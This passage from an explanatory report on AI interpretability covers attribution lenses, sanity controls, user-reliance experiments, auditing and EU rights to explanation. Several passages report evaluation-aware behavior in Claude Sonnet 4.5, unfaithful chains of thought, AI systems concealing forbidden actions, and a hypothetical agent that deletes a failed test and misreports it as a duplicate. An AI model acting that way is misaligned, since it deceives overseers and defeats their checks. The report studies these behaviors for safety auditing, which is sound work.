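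The original version gives all positions in the text equal weight, though some produce very noisy estimates. The R-lens calculates the derivatives differently, using rules that pass credit backward through the network layer by layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a further refinement, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original or the R-lens.

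Wang and colleagues used the original lens to detect unfaithful chains of thought. They tracked how strongly the activations pointed toward certain words during the reasoning, and trained a classifier on the patterns. In unfaithful reasoning, words tied to the question faded early, and words for explaining and reporting replaced them. Faithful reasoning stayed closer to the question, with more words for checking toward the end.

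Across five datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful examples and its accuracy on unfaithful ones) was 0.749 for a Qwen model and 0.737 for a Llama model. The best other methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would score 0.5. These results are promising, but the classifier learns from labels that may be wrong. It may also detect wrong answers rather than unfaithful reasoning, as Angdembay and colleagues found with simpler measures.

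### Models built to be readable

Developers could avoid some of this detective work by designing a model whose computation people can follow. One approach is a concept layer, which sends every answer through a list of named concepts. A program that judges wells might use this rule:

score for "unsafe" = 4 × (lead above the limit) + 3 × (bacteria present) − 2

A reader can see exactly how the concepts produced the score. But if a well contains arsenic and the list has no concept for it, the program can't take the arsenic into account. Designers can add an unnamed channel for everything else, which recovers some of the lost ability but lets an answer depend on information nobody can read. The part of the network that fills in the concepts also remains opaque, so a value meant to represent lead might partly reflect the user's tone.

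Another approach is to force most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained small models this way on computer code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one component detects a quotation mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

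Models designed to be readable need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are far less capable for a fixed computing budget. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees no sign that readable designs will become efficient enough for leading models. Readable models may still suit narrow tasks where a small model is good enough.

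### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The cause was a statistical mistake. If researchers test 1,000 spots and accept any result with a 5% chance of arising by accident, they should expect about 50 false findings.

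*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has a similar problem. The paper analyzes a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, while it processes 300 film reviews. Some of its activations still correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but it doesn't account for the probe's success. Even a random network passes on information about its input words, and words like "awful" are common in bad reviews. A probe can therefore extract the sentiment from the activations even if the network doesn't compute it. Other researchers have found similar problems with sparse autoencoders, which produce seemingly meaningful features from random networks, and with methods for finding circuits.

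*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demands that researchers compare a finding with what the same method produces when the supposed mechanism is absent. Suitable controls include:

- A network of the same design with random weights, to see whether the finding depends on training at all.
- The trained network with one block randomized, to see whether the finding depends on that block.
- Activations rotated at random, to see whether the original directions matter.
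- Shuffled labels, to see whether the method can fit meaningless data.
- Partly trained versions of the model, to see when the finding appears.

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained model and 74% of the time on versions of it with random weights. Training then accounts for only 6 points of the probe's accuracy, even if 80% is far better than guessing. The comparison needn't take much compute. If training made no difference, the trained model would beat all of 20 random versions 1 time in 21, or just under 5% of the time. Some of the other controls need only one run of the model.

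Even with these controls, several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. A network can contain two pathways that each produce an answer on their own, so disabling just one doesn't change the answer, as with the two passages that gave the well's lead reading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well, along with how uncertain they are and how much each leaves unexplained. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find ideas to test.

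A random network would be of little use as a control for the harmful-intent case, because it couldn't answer the questions. The main uncertainty in that case is whether suppressing other features would also restore accuracy. Random controls matter more for natural language autoencoders. The verbalizer produces fluent text, so researchers should check whether it also produces plausible descriptions of activations from a randomized model.

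### From full understanding to practical uses

For years, many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer language models completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up this goal to work on practical problems in AI safety. They were disappointed by the progress so far, including their own, and found that most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents.

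Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mainly trying to approximate activations more accurately with fewer features. The error never came close to zero, and nobody knew how small it had to be. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team expected classifiers built from features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

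Nanda and colleagues take their main example of practical work from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognizing tests. Researchers computed a direction for test awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Changing activations can itself cause bad behavior, so the increase may not come entirely from reduced test awareness. Nanda and colleagues call ruling this out a core difficulty.

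Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding can be enough. It is enough for an auditor testing a particular suspicion, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, but showing that a model has no hidden reasons at all would require a far more complete account. Nanda and colleagues still regard full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and propose judging it by the same practical results.

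Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. The reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both developments make monitoring activations more important. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory of how it works.

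## Giving explanations to users, auditors and courts

An explanation that serves one person may be useless to another. Most users read an explanation mainly to decide whether to accept the answer that comes with it, and unlike investigators, they can't test it before acting on it. An auditor needs to find out what caused a model's behavior. Someone whose loan application a bank has refused needs to know enough to contest the refusal.

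### Whether users make better decisions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table applies the same rates to a model that is right 90% of the time, though people might treat such a model differently.

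| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall | Correct overall if the model were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more often, whether they were right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. Total errors still fell slightly, because explanations prevented more errors when Theta was right than they caused when it was wrong.

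Sources helped with both, but these sources were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that gap may be because careful people open more links.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. A developer who trains a model to write more consistent explanations could therefore remove a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

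In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high school graduates judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants couldn't check the answers themselves, and half of the answers were right.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
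|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

One study concludes that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its figures don't support this for chains of thought, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Giving both sides looks promising, but with 25 people in each group, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

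In a larger experiment, described in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Participants saw GPT-4o's predictions either alone or with explanations of varying persuasiveness. They followed GPT-4o more often when it gave neutral explanations, but no kind of explanation changed how accurate people's own predictions were. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

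### How more trust can leave errors unchanged

In an invented example, a model judges whether 100 wells are safe and gets 80 right. A user who sees only its answers rejects 8 of the right ones and accepts 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 18 errors. When she also sees explanations, she rejects 4 right answers and accepts 14 wrong ones. She now trusts the model more, accepting 90 of its answers instead of 82, but she still makes 18 errors.

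If the model gets only 60 wells right and she accepts answers at the same rates, explanations raise her errors from 26 to 31. In general, when there are two possible answers, explanations reduce total errors only if

a × (rise in acceptance of right answers) > (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

where a is the model's accuracy. In the example, acceptance rises by 5 percentage points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, so explanations help only if the model is more than 80% accurate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the rises were 11.0 and 4.6 points, so explanations would help with any model that is more than about 30% accurate.

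The total also counts all errors equally, even though accepting a false "safe" could poison the user, while rejecting a correct one may only lead to another laboratory test.

### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations seem to work best when readers can check the reasoning against information they have. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which contain everything needed to answer them. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised people's agreement with its right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the 60% that the model's answers would have scored alone.

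Each group had only 20 people, and the benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. In one puzzle experiment, seeing the model's explanation after its answer made people more confident but no more accurate.

Doctors can check an explanation against a scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases, most of them with help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the others. Both groups followed its wrong diagnoses about equally often.

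However, better explanations may not be the cause. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its own diagnoses from 75% to 80%. Among cases where it was equally right in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out some of the cases where advice could matter most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Explanations did not significantly change how often they used right or wrong verdicts. But 83% of the people without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

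Explanations have had modest effects in other studies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not measurably reduce their ability to override wrong advice. A meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that adding explanations to AI advice helps little on average, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains. Developers should therefore test explanations with the people who will use them, on the kinds of questions those people will face.

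### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. A tester would compare people's accuracy, calibration, time and workload with and without the explanation. This is a better standard than asking people what they found helpful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind, but they also accepted wrong answers most often when shown them.

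One suggested use is for the model to supply arguments and leave the decision to a person, such as by giving a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. In the radiology experiment, the format of the model's answer affected how often radiologists followed its mistakes. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% when it gave one diagnosis.

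The main objection is that a false reason can be clear, persuasive and easy to act on. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant with the explanation that her income is too low. She takes a second job and reapplies, but the model rejects her again because the real cause was her short time at her current address. If surveyed after the first rejection, she would have rated the explanation highly. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

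Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this point. They write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", so an explanation must be faithful as well as actionable. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. The two positions are compatible if the explanation is about the world, as when it cites a laboratory report that the user can read. The loan applicant can't check her explanation this way, because it is a claim about the model's decision. The bank would have to test whether the model approves her application when her income is higher.

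### What auditors need

After an incident, an auditor has to find out what made the model act and whether a proposed fix would stop it from happening again. Suppose an AI agent that manages a town's water records deletes a failed test, then says that it was removing a duplicate. The auditor restores the original situation and runs the agent 100 times in each of three versions:

| Version | Runs in which the agent deletes the failed test |
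|---|---|
| Original situation | 40 |
| Without the duplicate record | 38 |
| Without an instruction to keep the failure rate low | 3 |

The instruction was the main cause, and removing duplicates from the records would have fixed almost nothing. She could show this only because the town had kept the full prompt, the tool outputs and the exact version of the model.

Before running these tests, she needed only a lead. If a tool suggests ten causes, one of them right, and each takes two hours to check, she will find the right one within 20 hours, even though each suggestion has a 90% chance of being wrong. Natural language autoencoders can therefore be worth using, although they seldom led auditors to a planted motive. A self-explanation can also be a lead, as long as she can check it without relying on the model's statements.

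An auditor checking a model before release has no incident to rerun, and she wants to show that the model has no dangerous hidden goal. A tool that produces good leads may not help her much. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a goal, and her method would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. If her method would find the goal 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1.1%. To clear a model for release, she therefore needs to know how often her method misses hidden goals, which she can measure only on models where somebody has planted one.

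Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations useful for audits, but not enough to safeguard systems that make high-stakes decisions by themselves. Those systems also need monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

### What European law requires

A legal duty on developers to make their models tell the truth is still only a proposal, but European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which didn't adequately explain it. The press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarizes the ruling under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR:

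- The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of his personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

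The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. The judgment also requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanations of decisions involving high-risk AI systems. These include systems for judging people's creditworthiness, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on people, they can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, not the developer. Safety components in critical infrastructure, including the water supply, are exempt.

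It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new date of December 2, 2027 applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in another chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the amendment didn't postpone began to apply on August 2, 2026. Read literally, Article 86 therefore already applies. However, the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed, so a court might find that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

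### Whether a language model's decision can meet the standard

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide on loans, and the model refuses an applicant. The model's own explanation would be easy to understand but might not describe the procedure it actually applied. A graph of its internal features might come closer to that procedure, but it would be incomplete and about as hard for the applicant to use as an algorithm.

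Rerunning the application with different data is more promising. The bank submits each version 50 times and includes a reworded copy as a control:

| Version of the application | Approvals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 4 |
| Same facts in different words | 6 |
| Monthly income of €2,600 | 43 |
| Two more years at the current address | 5 |

The bank can now tell her that a higher income would probably have changed the result and that more time at her address would not. This is the kind of information the Court suggested. The bank can produce it without access to the model's internals, but it needs continued access to the same version of the model.

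These results still don't describe the procedure, because they cover only the changes the bank tried and don't show how the model weighs income against everything else. They also show that the model approved 4 of 50 identical applications. A faithful explanation to the applicant would therefore have to include the fact that the refusal depended partly on chance.

No current technique can fully and intelligibly explain a decision that a large language model makes on its own. The Court's ruling concerned a credit assessment, not a language model, so it doesn't settle whether results like the bank's would be enough.

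The bank can reduce the problem by giving the model a smaller job. The model could extract the applicant's income and debts from her documents, and the bank could apply a written rule to refuse any loan whose repayments would exceed 40% of her income. The bank could then state the exact rule and the figures it used. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the documents, but the applicant could compare its figures with her payslips and contest any that were wrong.
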